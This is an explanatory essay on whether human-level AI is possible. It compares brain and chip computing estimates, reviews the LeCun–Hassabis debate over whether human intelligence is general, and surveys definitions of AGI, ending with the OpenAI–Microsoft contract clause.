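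The gap in data efficiency does not weaken the claim that human-level AI is possible. If people learn more from less data, then a more efficient learner than today's models already exists, and Sutskever takes this as "a proof that it can be done". The gap also doesn't show that a more efficient learner has to resemble a brain. Q Labs cut the data it needed by a factor of ten by training several ordinary networks and averaging their answers, and no one thinks children learn to talk that way.

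## Do differences in hardware matter?

If children learn from little data because their brains do a great deal of computing, then part of the gap between people and machines is in hardware. The large physical differences between brains and chips might limit what machines can do, or they might only affect speed and running costs.

### A brain and a chip

Each of the brain's 86 billion or so neurons collects signals through a branching tree of fibres called dendrites. When the voltage in its cell body passes a threshold, the neuron sends an electrical pulse, or spike, down another fibre to its synapses with other neurons. There the spike usually releases chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses and runs on about 20 watts.

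Spikes are slow and rare. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. The main reason is the energy that spikes require. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

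Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, runs at nearly two billion cycles per second, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, and draws up to 700 watts. Its 80 gigabytes of main memory sit beside the processor, which has to fetch numbers from there before working on them. A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it, so it doesn't need to fetch anything.

### How much computing does a brain do?

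Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do. He compares this to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in an existing one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

He relies mainly on what he calls the mechanistic method. It assumes that a process inside a cell matters only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model can leave out most of the chemistry. For the synapses, the calculation is:

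10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

One FLOP can add a synapse's strength to the next neuron's voltage, and the higher figure of 100 allows for complications such as the timing of the effect. The model must also calculate when each neuron fires. That takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron in a very simple model and about a million in the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith assumes that learning fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. He also assumes that other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, add little because they are slower or less precise.

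His shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), describes three other methods:

- **The functional method** starts from a program that does the job of one part of the brain and scales up. An image classifier that looks at ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can recognise, needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that this corresponds to 1% of what the visual cortex does, and that truly matching people would take 100 times more. The visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls his guesses "very made-up".
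- **The limit method** uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. An ideal computer that erased one bit per operation could do about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on 20 watts. This is a ceiling only if the brain's work involves erasing bits at a similar rate, and in theory a computer can do complicated calculations while erasing very few.
- **The communication method** estimates how much traffic the brain's connections carry and assumes that brains balance traffic and computing as supercomputers do. The research group AI Impacts got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s this way.

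Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is below 10%. He stresses how little anyone knows about how brains process information. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and manipulate everything in it, yet the methods didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

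### Is one neuron a network in itself?

The best evidence that the range is too low comes from research on single neurons. An artificial neuron adds up its inputs and applies a simple rule to the total. In a real neuron, the inputs interact in the dendrites before they reach the cell body. According to *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025), dendrites can detect the order and timing of inputs, which an artificial network would need extra layers to do.

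Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the complexity of a single neuron by training artificial networks to imitate it. A network with one hidden unit could predict the spikes of the simplest textbook neuron model to the millisecond. But when they used a detailed simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, only a network with seven layers, each 128 units wide, gave a good fit. The 2021 journal version gives a range of five to eight layers.

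Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, NMDA. How much current it lets through depends on the voltage around it, so neighbouring synapses affect one another, and the current lasts for tens of milliseconds. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his range.

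One reply is that the network was poorly suited to imitating a neuron. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with about 20 slowly fading memory values and a simplified dendritic tree. This model imitated the same simulated neuron with about 8,000 adjustable numbers, whereas the earlier network needed about 10 million. The reduction in computation is smaller. The paper reports about 18 million operations per sample, and each training sample lasts half a second, so the model needs roughly 4 × 10⁷ FLOP/s. For the whole brain, that comes to about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, still 40 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

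A standard simple model of a neuron scored 0.91 on the same task, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The threshold for a good fit was 0.991, so the simplest models miss something about how this simulated neuron behaves.

The brain may not depend on the detail that simple artificial neurons miss. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, an article from the research centre where Beniaguev and colleagues worked, says that imitating one neuron took 600 to 900 simple artificial ones, but leaves open how much of the neuron's ability the brain uses. The neuron they imitated was also a simulation receiving random inputs, not a living cell. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but as Carlsmith points out, that doesn't mean a hurricane can do what a supercomputer does. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) notes that researchers often get useful results by treating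 neurons as simple on-off units, because the brain represents information with whole populations of neurons.

Another reply is that the tree shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP, and each more complicated operation takes ten. A neuron that adds up its inputs and applies one complicated operation needs 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs first go to ten branches that each apply their own, the total rises only to 1,120. More branches would add more, but a branching tree can't have more junctions than inputs. However, this argument assumes that the model updates every input at every moment. Carlsmith's estimate counts only the inputs that receive a spike, so if the branches need constant updating, they could still raise the total by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

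Beniaguev and colleagues suggested a direct test, which is to teach a living neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher estimates. Even then, engineers could use many simple units in place of one complicated one. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) finds a trade-off between having more units and having more complicated ones when the total number of parameters is fixed.

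### What the estimates mean for chips

Dividing each estimate by the speed of an H100 gives a rough idea of the hardware needed to run one brain's worth of computing.

| Assumption | FLOP/s | H100 chips | Power | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ | 0.01 | 7 watts | about a third |
| Probably enough, in his view | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 700 watts | 35 times |
| Top of his range | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 70 kilowatts | 3,500 times |
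| Compact model of every neuron | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4,000 | 2.8 megawatts | 140,000 times |
| Seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 million | 1.4 gigawatts | 70 million times |

The brain might be slightly less efficient than today's chips or tens of millions of times more efficient, depending on what its neurons do.

Memory could be a tighter limit than speed. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would fill 1,250 H100s, even if a single chip could do all the arithmetic. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, he would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of the synapses, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step instead. An AI system may not need as many parameters as a brain has synapses, but Carlsmith's figures assume that memory is not a constraint.

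### Twenty years of thinking and one training run

A brain that uses 20 watts for 20 years consumes:

20 watts × 20 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours

A human brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours of energy in 20 years, which is about as much electricity as an average American home uses in four months. Most leading AI companies don't publish comparable figures for training, but Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours of H100 time. At 700 watts per chip, that is about 21,600 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling, or enough to run 6,200 brains for 20 years. Data centres have grown a lot since then, and one that draws a gigawatt uses as much energy in 13 seconds as a brain does in 20 years.

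These figures don't show that people are 6,200 times more efficient. Twenty years of upbringing produces one educated person, and the next person has to start from the beginning, whereas training produces a file that millions of people can use on any suitable computer. If a model did the work of more than 6,200 people, training it would have taken less energy than their brains used while growing up. The human figure also leaves out the rest of the body, which uses about four times as much energy as the brain, and the energy that parents and schools use. On the other hand, Llama 3.1 can't do everything that a 20-year-old can.

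A server with eight H100s can run the largest Llama 3.1 model and draws about 10 kilowatts, as much power as 500 human brains. If it handles 100 conversations at once, each accounts for about 100 watts.

Electricity might not be the main cost even for a very inefficient machine. A machine that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $16 an hour, which is less than many workers earn. The chips would cost more, since about 200 of them at $30,000 each would come to $6 million, or roughly $140 an hour over five years of constant use. Such a machine would be too expensive for most jobs but affordable for some.

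### Knowledge that can be copied

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton (2023) explains that digital computers use a lot of energy because manufacturers build them so precisely that exactly the same model can run on different machines. He considers this property valuable, and calls such a model "immortal" because it outlasts any one computer.

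Geoffrey Hinton describes an alternative to digital computers that he calls mortal computation. Such a machine would save power by using analog signals, such as continuously varying voltages, and by exploiting the quirks of its particular hardware, as a brain does. But its knowledge would work only on that hardware. According to Noema's report on one of his lectures, the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails, unless the machine has already passed it on through slow and inefficient teaching.

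Digital copies can also pool what they learn. During training, a company runs many copies of a model on different pieces of text. Each copy computes a change to its parameters, and all the copies apply the average. DigitalRosh's *Two Paths to Intelligence*, a summary of another lecture, says Hinton regards this sharing as a reason large digital systems may overtake people at acquiring knowledge.

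People share knowledge much more slowly than computers do. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that human actions convey only about 10 to 40 bits per second. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters of 16 bits each, and sending them at 40 bits per second would take more than 5,000 years. This calculation exaggerates the difference, because a short sentence can tell a well-informed listener a great deal, but a surgeon still cannot teach a student the skill gained from 20 years of practice in an afternoon.

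Companies don't yet make full use of this advantage. Without continual learning, a million copies at work don't automatically learn from one another's experience.

Digital hardware is faster and easier to extend than the brain. A chip goes through millions of cycles in the time a fast neuron takes to fire once, although the brain partly makes up for this by using billions of neurons at the same time. Engineers can add memory by installing more chips, whereas the skull limits the brain's size.

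### What brains have that chips lack

Keeping memory and processing together saves time and energy. Suppose a model has 80 billion parameters of one byte each, enough to fill an H100's memory. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all of them, which takes about 24 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.2 milliseconds, so the processor is idle for most of that time. Companies reduce the waste by serving many users at once, since one reading of the parameters can then produce a token for each user. A robot that runs a model only for itself can't share the readings this way.

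Brains also seem to learn locally. To train an artificial network, a computer calculates the error in the output and sends corrections back through every layer. A synapse, as far as neuroscientists can tell, changes mainly in response to the two neurons it connects and to chemicals that carry a general signal, such as reward. Researchers still debate whether brains also do something like the computer's calculation. Hinton's mortal computers would need a good local method, because they would have to learn without an accurate description of their own hardware. In 2022 he proposed one, the forward-forward algorithm, but tested it only on small problems.

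Engineers may be able to build low-power hardware that still lets programs be copied from one machine to another. IBM's NorthPole chip, from 2023, is an ordinary digital device with memory beside each of its 256 processing cores. This layout avoids much of the energy use of moving data, and any program written for one NorthPole chip runs on all of them. But the chip's memory holds only a few hundred megabytes, far too little for a large language model.

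A brain also has a body, which lets it act on the world and see the results. That matters for tasks such as nursing or plumbing, and perhaps for learning common sense. But engineers can give an AI a robot body, as Chalmers pointed out when he defended emulation.

### Does the brain's efficiency show that AI is hard?

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on birds and planes, Daniel Kokotajlo argues against inferring from the brain's complexity and low power use that human-level AI must be far off, as some people do. Even if advanced AI required only a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, he says, our brains would look just as they do now.

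Natural selection would have strongly favored a small, intricate brain even if a large, simple one were just as intelligent. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth much harder. A longer childhood would give an animal more time to learn but also give predators more time to kill it. Evolution was already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it could find clever shortcuts without much more trial and error. Much of the brain's complexity may also be there to make us want food, safety and children, not to make us intelligent. We should therefore expect the brain to be efficient and hard to understand whether AI is easy or hard to build, so these traits are almost no evidence either way.

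Kokotajlo says that a good argument of this kind has to show that AI must need a particular feature of the brain, and that engineers are unlikely to get that feature soon after they can train networks as large as a brain for as long as a human lifetime. Birds use energy more efficiently than planes, for instance, but planes turned out not to need that efficiency. Planes did need to steer and stay stable, as birds can, but engineers soon worked out how to do it. He found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. He regards this as only weak evidence about AI, since flight is a single example.

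The strongest reply to Kokotajlo's argument, which he sketches himself, is that AI may need too much data. An AI that runs a company or leads an army has to learn from limited experience, because by the time a slow learner has had enough practice, the world has changed and its mistakes have done damage. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn as efficiently as people. Larger networks do learn from less data, but if the amount they need falls too slowly as they grow, size alone won't close the gap. Kokotajlo isn't convinced, partly because he suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case about flight. The reply still has force, but it concerns how a system learns, and nobody has shown that efficient learning depends on living cells.

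None of the features of neurons described above meets both of Kokotajlo's conditions. A program can imitate the effect of NMDA receptors, and keeping memory beside the processor mainly saves time and power. If a computer can reproduce what neurons contribute to thinking, the difference in material does not rule out human-level AI, just as using metal for wings did not rule out flight.

But his argument doesn't show that a large, simple design would work or be affordable. Early aeroplanes could work despite wasting fuel, but if each copy of a human-level AI needed two million chips, engineers would have shown that such a machine is possible without making it useful for ordinary work. The brain proves that 20 watts is enough for human intelligence in neurons, but not that silicon chips can do the same work on the same power, or at a price anyone would pay.

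## Is human intelligence general?

Hassabis calls the human brain the only existence proof of general intelligence. This assumes that human intelligence is general, which LeCun denies. If LeCun is right, the brain shows that a machine could have the particular abilities people have, but it does not show whether any broader kind of intelligence is possible.

LeCun and Hassabis argued about this publicly in December 2025. On the podcast The Information Bottleneck, LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS". He said that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.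 He wrote that brains are "extremely general". Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely semantic, and that he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level".

In a lecture reported by Columbia Engineering, LeCun said he hated the term AGI but believed that machines can reach human-level intelligence. His team at Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI). In a 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said they pronounced the initials like *ami*, the French word for "friend".

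### Counting what an eye could detect

LeCun bases his main argument on a count, which he gave some years earlier in an interview with Lex Fridman (*Yann LeCun*, AI Podcast). About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, a visual task such as spotting a cat amounts to a rule that gives a yes or a no for every possible pattern of a million signals.

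Two fibres can form four patterns. Since each pattern can get a yes or a no, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Three fibres give eight patterns and 256 rules. A million fibres give 2^1,000,000 patterns, so the number of rules is:

2^(2^1,000,000)

In the interview LeCun gave the figure as 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of patterns.

To see how many of these rules brains could carry out, allow a generous 100 bits for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, to record which neurons it connects and how strongly. A complete description of a brain then takes 10¹⁷ bits, so there are at most 2^(10¹⁷) different brains. This includes every brain that learning could produce, because learning works by changing synapses. Even if each of these brains followed a different rule, together they would cover only this share of the total:

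2^(10¹⁷) / 2^(2^1,000,000) ≈ 2^(−10^301,030)

LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized".

The arithmetic is right, but the same limit applies to every physical object. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A computer that stored one bit in each could represent only 2^(10⁸⁰) rules, which is also a vanishing share. Even a black-and-white picture of 18 by 18 dots has about 3 × 10⁹⁷ possible patterns, so the computer couldn't represent every rule for such pictures. The count therefore shows that no brain or computer can be universal, but not that people are more specialised than anything else. LeCun can accept this, since he says that nothing is generally intelligent. But people who call humans general don't mean that we could learn all these rules.

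Almost none of the missing rules would be useful, either. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains why in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones. Most sequences have no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence. So the only way to state a typical rule from LeCun's count is to list all of its roughly 10^301,030 answers, which means nobody could even ask the question it answers.

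LeCun replies that we can't imagine the tasks that lie outside our comprehension. He gives the example of a gas. We describe it by its pressure, volume and temperature, and call the energy of the molecular motion we don't track "heat". He thinks this motion may contain strong patterns that we are not wired to perceive. If so, some of the missing rules would matter. This argument is more interesting than the count, but it needs an actual example of such a pattern. A machine might provide one by reliably predicting something that looks random to every human expert.

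### Averaging over every problem

The term that Hassabis used, "universal intelligence", has a formal definition. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" and later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, set it out with Marcus Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted to measure how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments, without referring to people. Their measure is:

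Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program. An environment μ is any world, game or task that a computer could run. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the total reward is never more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that can run it. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so simpler ones count for more. An environment that takes a 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1 in a million.

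AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, has the highest possible score because it considers every computable explanation of what it has observed. No computer can run AIXI, and no computer can calculate anyone's exact score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore generated random programs to serve as environments and averaged an agent's results over them. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so researchers who use different languages may rank the same agents differently.

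*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's justification for the weights, which appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. It is debatable whether simple environments deserve more weight, but the measure could not rank learners at all without unequal weights of some kind.

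Averaged equally over all possible problems, no learner does better than any other on cases it has not yet seen. This is a "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996. He and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search in 1997. Suppose a lamp has been on for three days and you have to guess whether it will be on tomorrow. Of all the possible histories that begin with three days on, half continue with a fourth day on and half with a day off. If every history is equally likely, guessing that the lamp will stay on is right half the time, and so is guessing that it will change. The same is true of any other method, however many days you have watched.

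In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, use this result to argue against any definition of AGI that claims true generality. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none to spend on each task if it had to learn infinitely many.

But the theorems assume that all problems are equally likely, in which case nobody could learn anything about the future from the past. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that real problems share a lot of structure and that the inductive bias of neural networks suits this structure. A learner that prefers simple answers can do well on all data with simple patterns. So the theorems don't rule out a single learner that is good at most of the problems that arise in practice.

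The argument about energy assumes that each task needs separate effort. Yet someone who learns to read can use the skill to study law, medicine or cookery. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks are related. They point out that it can also do harm when tasks compete for the same capacity or require conflicting changes to a network. The theorems can't establish how often each happens, so that has to be tested by experiment.

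The theorems do support the more modest claim that any successful learner must have assumptions that suit some problems better than others. Hassabis said as much in his post, and LeCun illustrated it in the Fridman interview with an imaginary operation. A surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. No information is lost, but signals from neighbouring points in the world now arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where cells connect mainly to their neighbours. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

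An artificial network in which every input connects to every unit in the next layer learns scrambled pictures just as well as normal ones, because its design doesn't depend on which points are neighbours. A convolutional network is designed to process nearby points together, so it learns normal pictures from fewer examples, but it loses this advantage when the pictures are scrambled. The visual cortex also processes nearby points together, so LeCun is probably right. The ferrets whose visual signals went to the hearing area don't test his prediction, because the rerouted fibres kept neighbouring points roughly together.

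### What a Turing machine can do

Hassabis argues that, in theory, a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He says this is true "in the Turing Machine sense" and that brains and foundation models are approximate Turing machines.

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite list of rules. It can carry out any algorithm. Turing modelled it on a person doing calculations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a mechanical method partly as one that a human could follow with only paper and pencil and no insight. So a patient clerk with unlimited paper can do whatever a Turing machine can. Without the paper, a person has finite memory and can't do everything a Turing machine can. The same is true of every physical computer, as the blogger niplav (2024) notes.

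LeCun conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning that with unlimited resources it could carry out any algorithm, but he said it is highly inefficient for most computational problems when time and memory are limited. In chess, for example, the machine that McCarthy described examined 200 million positions a second. A clerk working by hand at one position a minute would need about 380 years to examine that many.

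Following an algorithm is also different from learning one. The person in Searle's room can follow a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese but could not have written it. With unlimited time, a learner could try every possible program until one fitted the data, but for many problems the search would take longer than the universe has existed, so Hassabis's "enough time" can be far more than any real learner has.

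The Turing argument also applies to too many things. A home computer from 1983 is an approximate Turing machine, yet nobody considers it generally intelligent. niplav imagines arranging stimuli around a tulip so carefully that its growth carries out any chosen program. This would take far more preparation than giving a person pens and paper, but niplav sees that as a difference of degree. niplav suspects that people have some weaker kind of generality that other physical systems lack, or have less of, but doesn't know of a precise definition.

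Nothing is general by LeCun's count, and even an old home computer is general by the Turing standard, so neither standard can show whether people are special. To find that out, we have to look at what people learn in an ordinary lifetime.

### The case that people are specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two reasons for calling people general. One is that an average educated adult can already do many things, such as planning, moving around, reasoning and understanding what they see. The other is that people can specialise in whatever they choose, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because anyone who gives them defines generality as what humans can do and then treats humans as the model of it.

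Their first piece of evidence is Moravec's paradox, named after Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, are hard for computers, while some that people find hard, such as chess, turned out to be much easier for them. The usual explanation is that evolution prepared us for sight and movement over a long time, as Sutskever described, so we don't notice how difficult they are. LeCun said in the podcast that computers mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still couldn't do what any cat can.

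The paradox shows that our sense of what is difficult depends on our evolutionary history, which prepared us much better for some tasks than for others. It doesn't show that we can't learn the others. Evolution did not prepare us for calculus, but millions of students learn it every year.

The second piece of evidence concerns Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player ever. Goldfeder and colleagues say he isn't "actually any good at chess" compared with the best computers, and that writing a program that plays much better than he does is no longer particularly difficult. LeCun explains that people don't have enough memory to search through large numbers of possible moves.

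This is a good argument against treating the best human as the upper limit of ability. It is weaker as an argument about generality, which concerns how many different things someone can learn, not how well they do any one of them. Carlsen can also discuss the game in two languages and cook dinner, while the program that beats him can only play chess. People overcame a weakness in their own memory by writing that program, and this ability to build tools is part of what Hassabis means when he calls humans general.

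Echolocation, a third example, is evidence both for and against the generality of human intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues cite it as something many animals do well and people don't. Yet some blind people have learned to judge the size and distance of objects from the echoes of their own tongue clicks. Bats are far better at it, but these people acquired a useful form of the skill without a bat's specialised hearing.

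### Chess, mathematics and flight

Hassabis has a better argument than the one about Turing machines. He replied to the chess example that the amazing thing is that people invented chess at all, along with "all the other aspects of modern civilization from science to 747s". They did this with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Like Sutskever's point about mathematics and programming, this suggests that what evolution put into the brain works well beyond the tasks it was selected for.

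Chess is the weakest of these examples, because people designed it for themselves and would have dropped it if nobody could learn it. Flight and physics are stronger examples, because people didn't design how air and atoms behave. Physicists learned to predict the behaviour of electrons, even though our senses can't detect them and their behaviour is often counterintuitive.

People can find some of their own blind spots. They can't see radio waves or ultraviolet light, yet they discovered both and built instruments to detect them. There could still be whole sciences that no human will ever think of, and we wouldn't know, because we notice only our successes.

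Another objection is that no individual built the 747. It has around six million parts, and its design depended on thousands of engineers and centuries of written knowledge. A hunter-gatherer with the same kind of brain could not have made much progress on it alone. So the 747 is evidence of what people can do together, with writing and tools, and only indirectly of what one brain can do. This fits the view that people are specialists, since one engineer understood the engines and another the landing gear. But with a different upbringing, either could have learned the other's job or become a violinist.

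Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that people have an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize", but only within the range of tasks that we evolved to address. That range is hard to define. If it covers only the problems of Stone Age life, then aircraft design lies outside it and the claim is false. If it covers anything for which evolved abilities turn out to be useful, then the claim means little more than that people can learn what they can learn. To make a real prediction, they would need to name in advance some simple, useful tasks that people will fail to learn. The closest LeCun has come to doing so is the example of the scrambled optic nerve.

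### A proposed replacement

Goldfeder and colleagues classify the existing definitions of AGI, reject them, and want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) instead, which they define as AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills.

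They expect specialists to do best, and argue that folding proteins and folding laundry are jobs for two different systems. They point out that even some seemingly general models send each input to a specialised part of the network. But the brain also has specialised parts, and people can still learn many different things. Generality depends on how wide a range of tasks the whole system can cover, however it divides the work internally.

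The emphasis on learning is sensible, because nobody can list in advance every task that will matter. But SAI requires more breadth than most definitions of AGI. A system that could learn to beat people at everything they do, and could learn other tasks too, would be at least as general as a human in the sense Hassabis had in mind. SAI avoids the no-free-lunch theorems by excluding useless tasks, and a supporter of AGI can do the same. The paper also doesn't specify which tasks count as useful, so any score would depend on someone's choice of tasks.

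A test of SAI would also have to specify whether speed means hours, examples or computation, because the ranking of people and machines could depend on the choice. AlphaZero overtook the best chess program of its time after only a few hours of training, far faster than any human student could learn, but it needed thousands of times as many games as a human student.

### Which part is about words?

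If "general" means able to solve every computable problem, no brain has general intelligence and no machine ever will. If it means able to learn about as wide a range of things as people can, the human brain proves by definition that general intelligence is possible. LeCun and Hassabis can agree on all the facts and still choose different meanings. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the wording of a field's main goal matters because it might lead researchers merely to copy people. That is a reason to choose the name carefully, but it isn't evidence about human abilities.

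In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Steven Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence "meaningless", but exempts the general factor that psychologists derive from IQ tests. That factor reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others. Pinker compares it to horsepower, a meaningful quantity that doesn't explain how a car moves. The factor is a comparison between people, so it doesn't measure what share of possible problems humans as a whole can handle.

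Despite their different choice of words, the two men both said at Davos in January 2026, in separate remarks, that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

In the factual part of their dispute, LeCun expects people's ability to learn to drop steeply as problems become less like those their ancestors faced, while Hassabis expects a gentler drop. Researchers could test a version of the optic-nerve prediction without surgery by giving volunteers a video display that scrambles every picture in the same way and letting them practise for months. If they learned to recognise faces and cups almost as well as on a normal screen, LeCun would be wrong about how much the visual system depends on keeping neighbouring parts of an image together. Failure would be less conclusive, because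 adults may learn this less well than babies.

A broader test could use random programs, as Legg and Veness did. Researchers would create pairs of tasks with programs of the same length. One task in each pair would involve familiar things such as objects, paths and rivals, and the other would have rules unlike anything in ordinary life. People and machines would get the same amount of practice on both. If people learned the unfamiliar tasks only a little more slowly than the familiar ones, that would support Hassabis. If people did no better than guessing on most of the unfamiliar tasks while a machine learned both kinds, those tasks would be among the blind spots that LeCun says we can't see.

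## How does the comparison with humans shape researchers' definitions of AGI?

Most definitions of AGI use people as the standard, so they don't depend on the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis over whether human intelligence is really "general". But that standard can be based on the jobs people do, how well they do particular tasks, the mix of abilities in a human mind, or how quickly people learn. A machine may meet one of these standards and fail another.

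### Doing people's jobs

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's test with an "employment test". To pass, programs must be able to do "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in Foresight Institute, *robo habilis*), and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs they can do. The sample of jobs Nilsson gave his students includes manual work, so a program without a body could not fully pass (Nilsson 2008, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*).

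Nilsson hoped for general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs. But the fraction of jobs that machines can do doesn't show whether engineers have built one such system or many narrow ones.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A system that only matches people, or that needs constant supervision, doesn't qualify. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues like the definition's focus on results but point out that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. They also worry that a system creates economic value only when someone uses it, so a law against using a capable system could keep it from counting as AGI. They doubt that OpenAI has physical work in mind, since the company closed its robotics division in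 2021.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds that the charter leaves open which occupations count, how good the work must be, and how much supervision, time and money the machine may use. Whether a machine meets the definition also depends on the date. In 1800 most people in what are now rich countries worked on farms, and machines have since taken over most of that work. Nobody counts this as progress toward AGI, because people moved to jobs that machines couldn't do, and those became the valuable work. If this continues, machines could take over one job after another without ever doing most of the valuable work at any one time. Some forecasters avoid the problem by fixing a year, for example by asking when AI could do more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025.

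### A contract that depended on the word

For several years, a lot of money depended on OpenAI's definition of AGI. Microsoft made its first investment in the company, $1 billion, in 2019. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, OpenAI insisted on a clause that would end Microsoft's rights to later technology once OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter promises that AGI will benefit all of humanity, and the clause was meant to keep it from becoming one company's property. But the contract didn't define AGI, and OpenAI could make the declaration itself and so regain control of its technology.

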